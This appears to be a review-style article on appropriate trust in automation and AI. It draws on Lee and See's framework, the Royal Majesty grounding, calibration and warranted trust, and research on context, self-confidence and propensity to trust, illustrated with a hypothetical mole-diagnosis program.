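# Appropriate trust in automation and AI: how context, system characteristics and thinking shape it, and what this means for explanations

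## Trust, reliance and why more trust is not the goal

Appropriate trust in automation is trust that fits what a system can and will do for the person using it. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and now covers artificial intelligence (AI) as well as autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers. People can make the mistake of relying on a system that is failing or refusing one that would have helped. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that gave the field its central framework, begins with examples of both mistakes.

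### A ship and a paper mill

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable of the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading instead of satellite signals. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on its small display. These estimates did not account for wind or current. The autopilot could not detect the switch and kept steering by them while the ship drifted west of its course.

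The watch officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the plot was bound to agree with it. An alarm for bad position data compared the receiver's figures with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, but both used the same speed and heading inputs, so the alarm stayed silent. The bridge also had an independent radio-navigation set, which gave the correct position at the place of the grounding. On the last evening, lookouts reported red lights not normally visible from the proper lane, and then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He had also told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not, because, he testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". At 22:25 on 10 June the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought she was.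 Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Lee and See say that the ship drifted for 24 hours, while the NTSB found that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge among the probable causes, along with the cruise line's poor training, faults in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. It is partly an inference that the officers relied on the system too much because they trusted it. The receiver had worked well for three and a half years, and the investigators concluded that the officers may have come to think they did not need a second source of position.

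Lee and See's example of the opposite failure comes from paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff described in a 1988 book on computers at work. Some operators there rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of the controllers' potential benefits. According to The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, pulp-mill operators who had built up their skills over years of checking the pulp themselves now had to watch a computer instead. This change left some dependent on a machine they distrusted, while others came to rely on it so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the mill floor unless it also appeared on the screen.

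In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave these failures the names that researchers still use. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. They trace much of it to false alarms, which become more common when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the event is. Suppose an alarm catches every real fault and goes off wrongly in only one of every 100 checks. If a real fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, about ten of every eleven alarms are false, so an operator has reason to start ignoring them. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for when people automate a job without due regard for how this affects human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

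Lee and See describe misuse a little differently. They say it occurs when people unknowingly violate an assumption on which the automation depends and still rely on it. The Royal Majesty fits this description well. Its autopilot kept the ship on track as long as the receiver had a satellite signal, but the officers continued to rely on it after the signal was lost.

Encouraging workers to trust machines more might have helped in the mills. On the ship it would have made matters worse, because the officers already trusted the receiver more than was warranted that day. Reducing trust in general would not be a solution either, since the receiver had been accurate for years and a crew that habitually ignored it would have lost the use of a good instrument. The officers' trust needed to fall when the letters appeared on the display. Lee and See therefore hold that design should aim for trust that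 matches the system's capability, rather than for high trust.

### Attitude or willingness

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine that acts on the individual's behalf. People don't need to trust a system if they know for certain what it will do, or if they lose nothing when it fails. Trust guides people when a machine is too complex for them to understand fully, as is usual with a modern autopilot and even more so with a large AI model.

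The definition that Lee and See call the most widely accepted comes from research on organisations. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...", based on the expectation that the other will do something important to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other. This definition treats trust as an intention. A third group of writers treats trust as the behaviour itself, or as the state of vulnerability that results from it.

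Everyday speech mixes these senses of trust. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) imagine a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour, but stays on her usual road. If trust is an attitude, she may well trust the system. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, she does not trust it, at least on this trip. Wisniewski and colleagues connect the definitions with a simple model in which a person forms an intention by comparing what she expects to gain or lose with the system's help and without it. They call the expectations about going without the system "perceived risk", a slightly odd name because these include the chance that her usual road will be clear. A driver can therefore think well of the system and still ignore its advice because she expects her own road to be better.

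Lee and See prefer to treat trust as an attitude rather than as use of the machine, because use also depends on the operator's workload, how well she understands the situation and how confident she is that she can do the job by hand. A researcher who equates trust with use will attribute the effects of all these factors to trust.

### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen. A person first forms beliefs about a system from what they have seen, heard or read. From these beliefs they form an attitude, an evaluation with feeling in it, and trust is this attitude. The attitude inclines them toward an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is that behaviour. On the Royal Majesty, the officers apparently believed that GPS was better than the other position instruments.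 They trusted it, meant to navigate by it, and plotted their hourly fixes from it. Investigators could observe only the plotting directly and had to infer the rest from testimony.

Trust and reliance come at different points in the sequence, so one can occur without the other. Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, describes a bank's data analyst, Linda Winthrop, who depended on a central computer system for most of her information but had little or no trust in it. The system sometimes garbled or lost her data. Even when it ran smoothly, she doubted that it was doing the right calculations, so she kept parallel records and reworked most figures by hand, which made a report take almost twice as long as it should have. A log of her activity would have shown regular use despite her distrust. Her case also supports Lee and See's caution that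 reliance is often a matter of degree rather than all or nothing.

Trust without reliance has more ordinary causes. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. For example, a driver who fully trusts her cruise control may still leave it off for a two-minute trip.

Refusal to use a system is no easier to interpret than use. Zuboff describes another bank system, built to take over routine credit calculations. Six months after it was installed, none of the department's twenty analysts had used it. She explains this by the analysts' belief that the system encroached on the part of their job they regarded as thinking, rather than by doubts about its arithmetic. One of them asked why he should let it do his thinking for him. This is disuse if the system would have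 helped, but it is far from clear that better evidence of its accuracy would have changed anyone's mind.

### How the idea reached AI

In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust might govern dealings between people and automation much as it governs dealings among people. The proposal to match that trust to the machine came later. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) begins its timeline with Bonnie Muir's 1987 model of trust between humans and machines, for calibrating users' trust in decision aids, programs that advise a person who makes the final choice. Mehrotra and colleagues report that Bauhs and Cooke found in 1994 that information about an expert system helped people bring their confidence (the attitude in the sequence above) into line with the system's reliability, but had little effect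 on their willingness to take its advice (the behaviour).

Interest in appropriate trust grew slowly, then steeply, between 2012 and 2022. Mehrotra and colleagues think AI's increasing complexity and its spread into everyday life are likely causes. AI systems advise on money, health and transport, where errors can have serious consequences, and a system that performs well on most cases can still fail unpredictably on some. An AI model usually has no distinct change of mode like the Royal Majesty's. It can give a wrong answer in the same form and tone as a right one, so the user has fewer signs of failure than the ship's officers had. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of appropriate trust in AI, and Mehrotra and colleagues see the confusion between appropriate trust and appropriate reliance as part of the problem.

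Lee and See's framework, still the usual starting point, has four elements. Appropriateness is how well a person's trust matches what the system can actually do, and they describe it in three terms. Roughly, calibration is whether trust is at the right level, resolution is how finely it reflects differences in capability, and specificity is whether it attaches to the right function at the right time. Context includes the individual, the organisation, the culture and the work surroundings, and it affects every stage from belief to behaviour. System characteristics are what a person can learn about the machine: its performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (why it was built). Cognitive processes are how people turn this information into trust, through analysis, analogy and feeling. On this account, one cannot judge a person's trust from its level without also knowing what the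 system could do in that situation and what the person was able to find out.

### What an AI system can tell its user

Much work on AI tries to improve trust by improving the information users receive. Mehrotra and colleagues list confidence scores, explanations, warning signals and messages about uncertainty as separate approaches. In a broader sense, all of these are explanations, since each gives the user information about why a system produced an output, how it works or where it may fail. The main kinds are easiest to compare in one example, a program that examines a photograph of a mole and advises a doctor whether to remove it.

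The program can highlight features by colouring the parts of the photograph that most influenced its answer. One way to find these parts is to cover one patch of the photograph at a time and record how much the answer changes. If the colour lands on a ruler lying beside the mole, the doctor learns that the ruler strongly influenced the answer. For a loan application, the highlights would be a ranked list of entries such as income and existing debt.

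It can also show earlier photographs that the program treats as similar to this one, each with its laboratory result. The doctor then judges whether the similarity matters medically.

Written explanations give reasons for an answer in sentences, for instance that the mole has an irregular border and several colours. Language models produce such text fluently. It reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, but it is not guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the answer.

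Confidence is usually a number attached to a single answer, such as 80 per cent. The number is informative only if about 80 of every 100 answers the program has given with that figure were correct. It can help the doctor decide which cases to check again, though it gives no reasons for the answer.

A statement of limits describes the conditions in which the program performs badly. For example, it might warn that the training data contained few photographs of dark skin and that errors are more frequent on such photographs. The warning can appear once in the instructions or whenever the condition applies. The letters on the Royal Majesty's receiver were a warning that appeared when the condition applied, and they stayed on the display for more than a day. The watch officers understood what the letters meant, but every one of them testified that he had not seen them during his watch.

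## What makes trust appropriate

Lee and See explain appropriate trust with a diagram. The horizontal axis shows the automation's capability, which they also call its trustworthiness, and the vertical axis shows how much a person trusts it. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. People above the diagonal overtrust the system, which may lead to misuse. People below it trust the system less than its capability supports, which may lead to disuse. When the Royal Majesty's antenna cable came loose, the receiver's capability fell sharply but the officers' trust did not, which put them well above the diagonal.

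### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches a system's capability. On a plot of trust against capability, a well-calibrated person is on or near the diagonal. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when a large change in what the system can do barely affects the person's trust.

*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment that would put numbers on both axes. Players sort puzzle pieces from a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to an automated agent called Otto. Otto never puts a piece in the wrong place, but it sorts only 20, 50 or 80 per cent of pieces in time, depending on the round. The belt stops every 20 pieces, and the player rates how much they trust Otto. A player who answers 20, 50 and 80 in the three rounds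 is on the diagonal throughout. One who answers 45, 50 and 55 is right on average but has poor resolution, because a 60-point spread in capability produces only a 10-point spread in trust. This reading, like the diagram, assumes that "50" on a trust scale means the same as 50 per cent of pieces sorted, and it isn't obvious that people use trust scales this way.

A person's trust has high functional specificity when it reflects the capabilities of particular functions and modes, and low functional specificity when it reflects those of the system as a whole. Suppose the program that examines photographs of moles also measures each mole's width, and that it measures almost perfectly but diagnoses much less well. A doctor with a single level of trust for the whole program would trust its diagnoses as much as its measurements.

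Trust with high temporal specificity follows a system's capability from moment to moment, while trust with low temporal specificity follows only long-term changes. Lee and See also use the term for how people should adjust their trust when a change in the situation affects what the system can do. The Royal Majesty's officers did not adjust their trust when this happened.

### Clear and blurred photographs

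Suppose the mole program is right on 90 per cent of clear photographs and 60 per cent of blurred ones, and that 80 per cent of photographs are clear. Overall, it is right 84 per cent of the time (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60). A doctor who expects 84 per cent accuracy on every photograph is calibrated on average, but she undertrusts the program by 6 points on clear photographs and overtrusts it by 24 points on blurred ones. These errors cancel in the average only because clear photographs are four times as common.

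They matter once she acts on her trust. Suppose she is right 75 per cent of the time on her own, for both kinds of photograph, and follows the program whenever she expects it to do better. The table compares her with three equally skilled colleagues who use the same rule.

| Doctor | Trust on clear photographs | Trust on blurred photographs | Average trust | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
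| Same trust everywhere | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Slightly less trust on blurred | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Too little trust on both | 70% | 40% | 64% | 75% |
| Trust that matches on both | 90% | 60% | 84% | 87% |

Three of the four doctors have an average trust equal to the program's true accuracy. Only the last gains the extra three points, because she follows the program on clear photographs and uses her own judgement on blurred ones. The doctor with trust of 70 and 40 per cent has excellent resolution, since the gap between her two figures equals the gap in the program's performance. But her resolution doesn't help her, because she underestimates the program on both kinds of photograph and never follows it.

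Trust that matches a program's average accuracy can also stop matching it when conditions change. If the clinic buys a poor camera and half the photographs come out blurred, the program's overall accuracy falls to 75 per cent, even though the program itself hasn't changed. The doctor who trusts it at 84 per cent on every photograph now overtrusts it on average as well as on the blurred photographs, and by always following it she does no better than she would alone. The doctor with separate levels of trust for clear and blurred photographs doesn't need to adjust them. She still knows when to follow the program, and she is right 82.5 per cent of the time.

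A person should sometimes follow a system even when her trust in it is low. If blur cut the doctor's own accuracy to 50 per cent, the program would be more accurate at 60 per cent, so she should follow it on blurred photographs while expecting it to be wrong on four in ten.

Wisniewski and colleagues therefore judge the decision instead of the attitude. They call trust appropriate when "the trust decision that should occur, does occur", and the right decision depends on the likely outcomes with and without the system. The driver in their example can judge her navigation system accurately and still follow it onto a worse road, because she has too little confidence in her own sense of the traffic. A doctor who knew the program's figures exactly could make the same mistake. If she thought she was right on only half of the blurred photographs, when the true figure was 75 per cent, she would follow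 the program on all of them and lose the three points.

### The lucky match

Most definitions of appropriate trust require only that trust match trustworthiness, however the person arrived at it. Suppose a doctor trusts the mole program at 90 per cent on clear photographs and 60 per cent on blurred ones because the screen looks attractive when the photograph is sharp and shabby when it is not. Her trust matches the program's accuracy exactly, but by luck. If an update cut the program's accuracy on clear photographs to 65 per cent, the screen would look the same and she would still trust it at 90 per cent.

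Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, exclude such cases by calling trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. Trust passes this test if changing the system's real capability would, at least in theory, change the person's trust. Their example is also a polished interface, which often accompanies a good model because a large budget tends to produce both, though neither causes the other. If a user's trust comes from the interface, making the model worse will not reduce that trust. They cite a 2018 study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

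Jacovi and colleagues accept that people can place unwarranted trust in a trustworthy system, in which case the trust does them no harm. Mehrotra and colleagues go further and allow that such trust can be appropriate, giving the example of a shopper who trusts a website partly because it looks good. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters in practice when a system changes, as AI systems do with each new version. If a person's trust matches what the system can do today, that is poor evidence that it will still match a month later, unless the trust depends on what the system can do.

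The causal test also has a gap, because trust can have the right cause but the wrong level. Warranted trust is therefore not always calibrated, although Jacovi and colleagues say that other writers sometimes call it that. A doctor's trust might rise and fall with the program's accuracy but always stay 20 points too high. Her trust is warranted by their definition, because changing the program changes it, yet she overtrusts the program on every photograph. For trust to be appropriate and stay that way, it needs both the right level and the right cause.

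Philosophers also ask whether the person has good reason for her trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) takes three terms from the philosopher McLeod. Well-grounded trust is what human factors researchers call calibrated trust. Justified trust rests on some indication that the trust is right, so trust that is right by chance is not justified. Trust is plausible if its preconditions hold, which rules out trust between enemies, for example. Trust can be justified without being well-grounded. If a hospital gave its doctors careful test results for a program, but someone had secretly falsified them, the doctors' trust in the program might be justified, but it would neither match the program's real capability nor be caused by it.

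### What the trust is about

Whether a person's trust matches a system's trustworthiness, or comes from it, depends on what she trusts the system to do. Jacovi and colleagues call this a contract, an idea they take from the philosophers Hawley and Tallant. A contract is an explicit or implied statement of what the system will do in a given context, and it can concern accuracy, privacy or equal treatment. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can do what the contract states. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) builds on the same idea and calls the full set of a system's contracts its "trustworthiness profile".

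The psychologist Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi and colleagues quote, was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure that it would crash on long ones. He argued that no single level of trust describes his attitude. Jacovi and colleagues answer that it can be described by a separate level of trust for each contract. This is close to Lee and See's functional specificity, but the term "contract" also implies that the developer is obliged to deliver what users have reason to expect.

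When the contract is accuracy, Jacovi and colleagues conclude, trusting a model means trusting that the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones are available to the user, rather than trusting its general performance. They compare two models for a yes-or-no task, both right half the time. One guesses at random. The other is right more often on some kinds of case than on others, and an explanation reveals which. For example, the second model might assess equal numbers of salaried and self-employed loan applicants, and be right for 90 per cent of the salaried applicants and 10 per cent of the self-employed ones. A loan officer who knows only that the model is right half the time has no use for it, but one who knows the pattern can follow it on salaried applicants and judge the others herself. In Lee and See's terms, explanations of this kind improve resolution.

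Warranted trust can have two sources. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, much as a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its answers, and this process has to match her prior idea of sound reasoning. A small decision tree, which works through a short series of questions, is easy to read, but a layperson who doesn't know how an expert should decide the matter cannot gain intrinsic trust from reading it.

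Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be expert opinion, results from actual use, or performance on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation. If the maker of the mole program tested it only on clear photographs, the published figure would be 90 per cent. A doctor who believed this figure for every photograph would overtrust the program by 30 percentage points on blurred ones, even though the figure came from its real performance.

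### Whether values belong in the standard

So far, trustworthiness has meant accuracy, but a patient can have good reason to regard two equally accurate programs differently. For example, two mole-checking programs might each be right on 90 per cent of clear photographs. One errs mostly by missing cancers, and the other mostly by recommending needless removals, because its maker sells to clinics that earn a fee for each removal. Trust that matched accuracy would be the same for both.

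Several writers therefore include values in trustworthiness. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes that AI systems on which people depend for knowledge should show competence, make claims that are open to refutation, and behave with the virtues people expect of someone who gives testimony or advice, such as honesty and conscientiousness. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish performance trust from moral trust. Moral trust is a judgement about whether a system is ethical and sincere, which people can make whether or not the system has any morals. They note that autonomous weapons might become more efficient than soldiers, but that people strongly distrust such weapons, largely because they seem less moral. One preprint they cite compared 20 AI systems and found that performance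 was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

These findings describe what affects people's trust rather than what should affect it. *I Don't Know* (2026) reports hints from experiments that people trust a system more appropriately when its values resemble their own. But apparent shared values could also work like the polished interface, since a system that repeats a user's values back to her may gain her trust without being any more accurate or careful of her interests. Another problem is whose values count. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a self-driving car more if it protects them as passengers than if it protects pedestrians, and pedestrians would hardly accept this as a test of trustworthiness.

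A contract can cover some values. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user may trust a model not to discriminate because it performs equally well for two large groups of people of different races. They add that fairness has several formal measures, each capturing a different aspect, and that no system can satisfy all of them. So the user has to know which measure a contract adopts before she can judge whether her trust matches it. The maker of the second mole program could fully keep a contract about accuracy while breaking the one its patients would care about.

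### How researchers use the terms

Mehrotra and colleagues examined how published research defines appropriate trust. They searched for studies from 2012 to mid-2022 and ended with 65 papers. Three quarters of the articles whose full text they sought gave no definition. Among the 65, the most common terms were calibrated trust (16 papers), appropriate reliance (8) and warranted trust (6). A quarter introduced new definitions, often without relating them to earlier ones.

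Definitions of "appropriate trust" fall into three groups. Some compare trust with the system's performance or reliability. Others compare it with trustworthiness more broadly, or require the person's beliefs about the system to be justified. The rest are calculations, such as the share of tasks on which people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice.

The same person's trust can be appropriate under one of these definitions and inappropriate under another. One paper in the review defines trust as calibrated if it matches the system's reliability. The doctor who trusts the mole program at 84 per cent on every photograph meets that definition. Another paper, on teams of people and robots, defines trust as appropriate when people use the robot for the parts of a task it does better or more safely and do the rest themselves. The doctor doesn't meet this definition, because she also leaves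 the blurred photographs to the program.

Mehrotra and colleagues use a scheme from the philosopher Michael Bratman to sort the terms by whether each describes a belief, an intention or an action.

| Term | Level | Meaning in the review's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | Belief | The person's belief about the system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness |
| Calibrated trust | Belief | The same match, reached by correcting over- and undertrust through repeated use |
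| Warranted trust | Belief | The system's trustworthiness caused the trust |
| Contractual trust | Belief | The person believes the system will keep a contract, whether or not it will |
| Well-placed and responsible trust | Intention | What the person intends to do suits the system's trustworthiness |
| Justified trust | Action | What the person does suits the system's trustworthiness |

The scheme separates concepts that other writers conflate, but its terms are still used differently elsewhere. "Justified" describes behaviour here, whereas McLeod applies it to a person's grounds, and one paper in the review uses it for trust that lets people predict the model's output. "Calibrated" implies a process in this scheme but only a correspondence in Lee and See's. The review also reports Chiou and Lee's more radical view that calibration should not be the goal.

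More recent work has not resolved the confusion. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes misplaced trust as a mismatch between trusting actions and the system's trustworthiness, which makes it a matter of reliance in Lee and See's terms. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) treats appropriate, calibrated and warranted trust as the same thing, trust caused by trustworthiness. It also observes that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, typically by varying how trustworthy a tool is and recording how much people rely on it. Such an experiment can show that reliance changed with the tool, but that alone does not show whether the users' attitude changed as well.

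### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk about trust in machines at all, because nobody can trust a machine (in McLeod's terms, such trust is not plausible). *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws the argument from accounts of trust between people. Annette Baier held that trusting someone means relying on their good will rather than on their dependable habits. Karen Jones added the expectation that the other person will be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. For Russell Hardin, you trust someone only if you believe that your interests are part of theirs. *Data over dialogue* (2025) concludes that an AI system has no good will and no motive to act in anyone's interests, so on these accounts people can rely on it but cannot trust it.

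One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether you could feel betrayed. You may feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but at most annoyed when a stool collapses under you. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) applies this test to a car and finds that it makes little sense to feel betrayed by one. Some philosophers add that you cannot be betrayed by someone you monitor, so monitoring them means you do not trust them. By that standard, a doctor who checks every answer from the mole program would not be trusting it even if the program were a person. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition, by contrast, allows for trust whether or not you can monitor the other person.

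Everett and colleagues report that other critics worry that calling AI trustworthy treats it as a moral agent and shifts attention away from the developers, who can be held to account. In a simulated drone-strike task, people with AI assistance felt less responsible for their decisions than people without it. This fits the critics' concern, but it does not show that the language of trust was the cause.

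One reply, from Everett and colleagues, is that people apply social rules to machines. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". They grant that the philosophers may still be right about the concept of trust, since people could be making a widespread mistake. Even so, the evidence shows that psychologists have something real to study.

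Jacovi and colleagues make this tendency part of their definition of AI. They count automation as AI only if the user attributes intent to it, and they describe people's attitude to other machines as reliance. People feel betrayed when a system they attribute intent to fails them, so "reliance" seems to Jacovi and colleagues too weak a word for that case. Awkwardly, their definition implies that if one doctor thinks of the mole program as a colleague and another as a measuring instrument, only the first can trust it, even if both expect exactly the same of it and use it in the same way.

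One can also reject the requirement for motives. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) grounds rational trust in demonstrated reliability, a good fit with the subject and openness about limitations. Where a system lacks these, for example because it has a poor record or shows repeated bias, users are right to withhold trust. This is a workable standard for believing an AI system's output. A philosopher who follows Baier would call it a standard for reliance rather than trust, and it is hard to see what could persuade either side to change how it uses the word "trust".

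Most of Lee and See's framework holds whether or not the attitude they define is trust. If it is not trust, it is still an expectation, which can be too high or too low. It can be higher for clear photographs than for blurred ones or the same for both, and it can concern a single function or the whole system. The doctor who follows the program only where it is more accurate than her own judgement still gets 87 per cent right. The causal test also still applies, because asking whether a system's real capability produced a person's expectation requires no mention of motives.

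In research on trust between people, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman named three grounds for trusting someone: ability, integrity (holding to acceptable principles) and benevolence (meaning well by the person who trusts). *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) finds that ability applies to AI reasonably well, while benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily with non-agentive software". Lee and See's counterpart to benevolence is purpose, which they tie to what the designers intended. Much of the concern with benevolence and integrity can therefore be restated as a claim about the people behind a system. A doctor who doubts the motives behind the program that favours removals is distrusting its maker, who can have motives and bear responsibility.

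Jacovi and colleagues accept this division. They regard trust based on the developer as trust between people by proxy, and say their definition of warranted trust does not apply to it. A doctor may therefore need to judge separately how the program will perform on the photograph in front of her and whether its maker deserves her trust. A low opinion of the maker would not make the program less accurate on clear photographs, but it would give her a reason to check which kind of error the program makes more often.

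## How the person, the organisation and the task shape trust

Two doctors can use the same mole program on the same photographs and trust it to different degrees. Lee and See attribute much of this variation to context, and their diagram links each contextual factor to a stage in the sequence from belief to behaviour. The stage matters because better evidence about the system may help if a factor lowers trust, but may change nothing if the factor only stops people from acting on the trust they have.

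| Stage | Factors that Lee and See place there | What this could look like in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Forming beliefs | Reputation, gossip, features of the interface | A colleague describes a cancer that the program missed |
| Forming and revising trust | Predisposition to trust, culture, structure of the organisation | A doctor who takes readily to new tools treats the story as an exception |
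| Forming an intention | Self-confidence, workload, perceived risk, effort of engaging the system, wish to explore it | A specialist who is sure of her own eye plans to decide without the program |
| Acting | Time constraints, configuration errors | The clinic is running late, so a doctor skips the program she meant to use |

These stages overlap. A doctor's predisposition to trust sets her starting level of trust but also affects how she interprets new evidence. A colleague's story can also set her starting level if she hears it before she first uses the program. Context also affects the system, since bad weather or poor maintenance can make automation less capable.

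### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir revised this scheme by dividing trust itself into three layers (summarised in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024). Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general, which varies with age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the occasion, including the difficulty and risk of the task, the workload, and the person's mood, attention, expertise and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from experiencing how the technology performs. A doctor might be wary of software in general, trust the mole program somewhat more on a day when she is tired, and trust it much more after a year of watching its results.

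Hoff and Bashir's model treats self-confidence as one of the factors that shape situational trust, whereas in Lee and See's diagram it comes after trust and competes with it when the person decides what to do. This difference affects how to interpret a refusal to use a system. On Lee and See's account, an operator who switches off a controller may still trust it but have more confidence in her own ability. Lee and See cite an analysis by Lee and Moray in which operators' trust in a particular controller was independent of their self-confidence. This supports treating trust and self-confidence as separate, at least for the simulated plant Lee and Moray studied.

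### Trust compared with self-confidence

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments with a simulated, partly automatic pasteurisation plant. Operators divided the work between three automatic controllers and manual control, and rated both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. Moray supervised the research, and the two published an article under the same title in 1994.

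Operators tended to use an automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and to take over by hand when their self-confidence was higher. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in the controller at 7 out of 10, but one rates her own ability at 5 and the other at 9. The first would lean towards automatic control and the second towards manual control, even though they trust the controller equally.

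Lee fitted a statistical model that followed trust and self-confidence over time and allowed each operator a standing bias. The model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in use of the three controllers, though the biases explained only part of this. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results and showed that the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes to automation. Lee and See add that reliance has inertia, meaning that people tend to continue with whatever they are doing.

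Studies that compare one person with another find a much weaker link between trust and use. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected published correlations between people's trust in a system and how much they used it or followed its advice. The weighted average was about .15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2 per cent of the differences in use. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) likewise concludes that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more.

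These results are compatible because Lee followed changes over time, while Patton compared different people. Each operator may use a controller more as her trust in it rises, even if a trusting expert uses it less than a wary novice who doubts her own skill. Patton's list includes three correlations from an earlier study by Lee and Moray with 18 participants, all slightly negative. With so few people, these could easily be due to chance, but they don't suggest that more trusting operators used the controllers more.

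Patton also tested the comparison with self-confidence in a new setting. She gave 155 students, five of whom she later excluded, two warehouse tasks to do at once. On one half of the screen, packages gradually filled a truck, and students had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. On the other half, they matched barcodes. An optional alert signalled when to dispatch the truck, but it was wrong for two trucks in every 15. After trying the tasks with and without the alert, students chose whether to have it on for the next block.

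Students who never chose the alert rated their self-confidence far above their trust. The gap was smaller among those who chose it once, and smallest among those who chose it both times. This agrees with the earlier work, but the students gave their ratings after the block in which they acted on their choice. Dispatching trucks by hand could have made some of them more confident, so the gap may partly be a result of the choice rather than a reason for it.

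Participants' self-confidence also did not follow their performance. In the easier version, they dispatched 63 per cent of trucks correctly and rated their self-confidence at 6.55 out of 10 and their trust in the alert at 5.49. In the harder version, they dispatched only 57 per cent correctly, but their self-confidence did not fall significantly. Lee and See cite a more direct demonstration from 1993, in which Liu, Fuld and Wickens gave people automation that copied their own performance. People were more confident in themselves than in the automation, although both performed equally well.

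Low self-confidence can add to the workload of someone who distrusts a system. In a driving study that Lee and See describe, drivers who had little trust in automated hazard signs and little confidence in themselves could not rely comfortably on either, and their workload rose.

### Trusting people and gullible people

Some people trust more readily than others. The psychologist Julian Rotter used a questionnaire to measure how readily people trust other people. Answers to its items were fairly consistent (a coefficient of 0.76), and scores taken seven months apart correlated at 0.56. The tendency is therefore fairly stable, though people's scores do change.

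People who score high on propensity to trust are no more gullible than low scorers, according to the research that Lee and See review. One study found that people with a high propensity to trust were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found something similar in 1993 when they compared people's scores on a complacency scale, which measures a general tendency to trust automation, with how many automation failures they detected. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers, who were supposedly more complacent, detected 53.4 per cent of failures, while the low scorers detected 18.7 per cent.

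A high starting level of trust does not necessarily mean poor resolution. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a system's capability. A hospital that assumed trusting people were gullible might have its most sceptical doctors supervise its mole program. If Singh and colleagues' result held there, those doctors would miss more errors. Lee and See offer their suggestion only as a possibility to investigate, and one condition of one experiment cannot establish it. Their broader conclusion is that scores on the complacency scale have no clear relation to misuse.

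Propensity to trust matters most when people know little about the system. McGrath and colleagues cite evidence that individual differences strongly influence trust in AI early on, before the operator has much direct knowledge of the system. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describe the same pattern in trust between people, who gradually rely less on their general tendency to trust and more on their judgement of the particular person. A small initial difference can still last, because someone who never turns a system on learns little about it.

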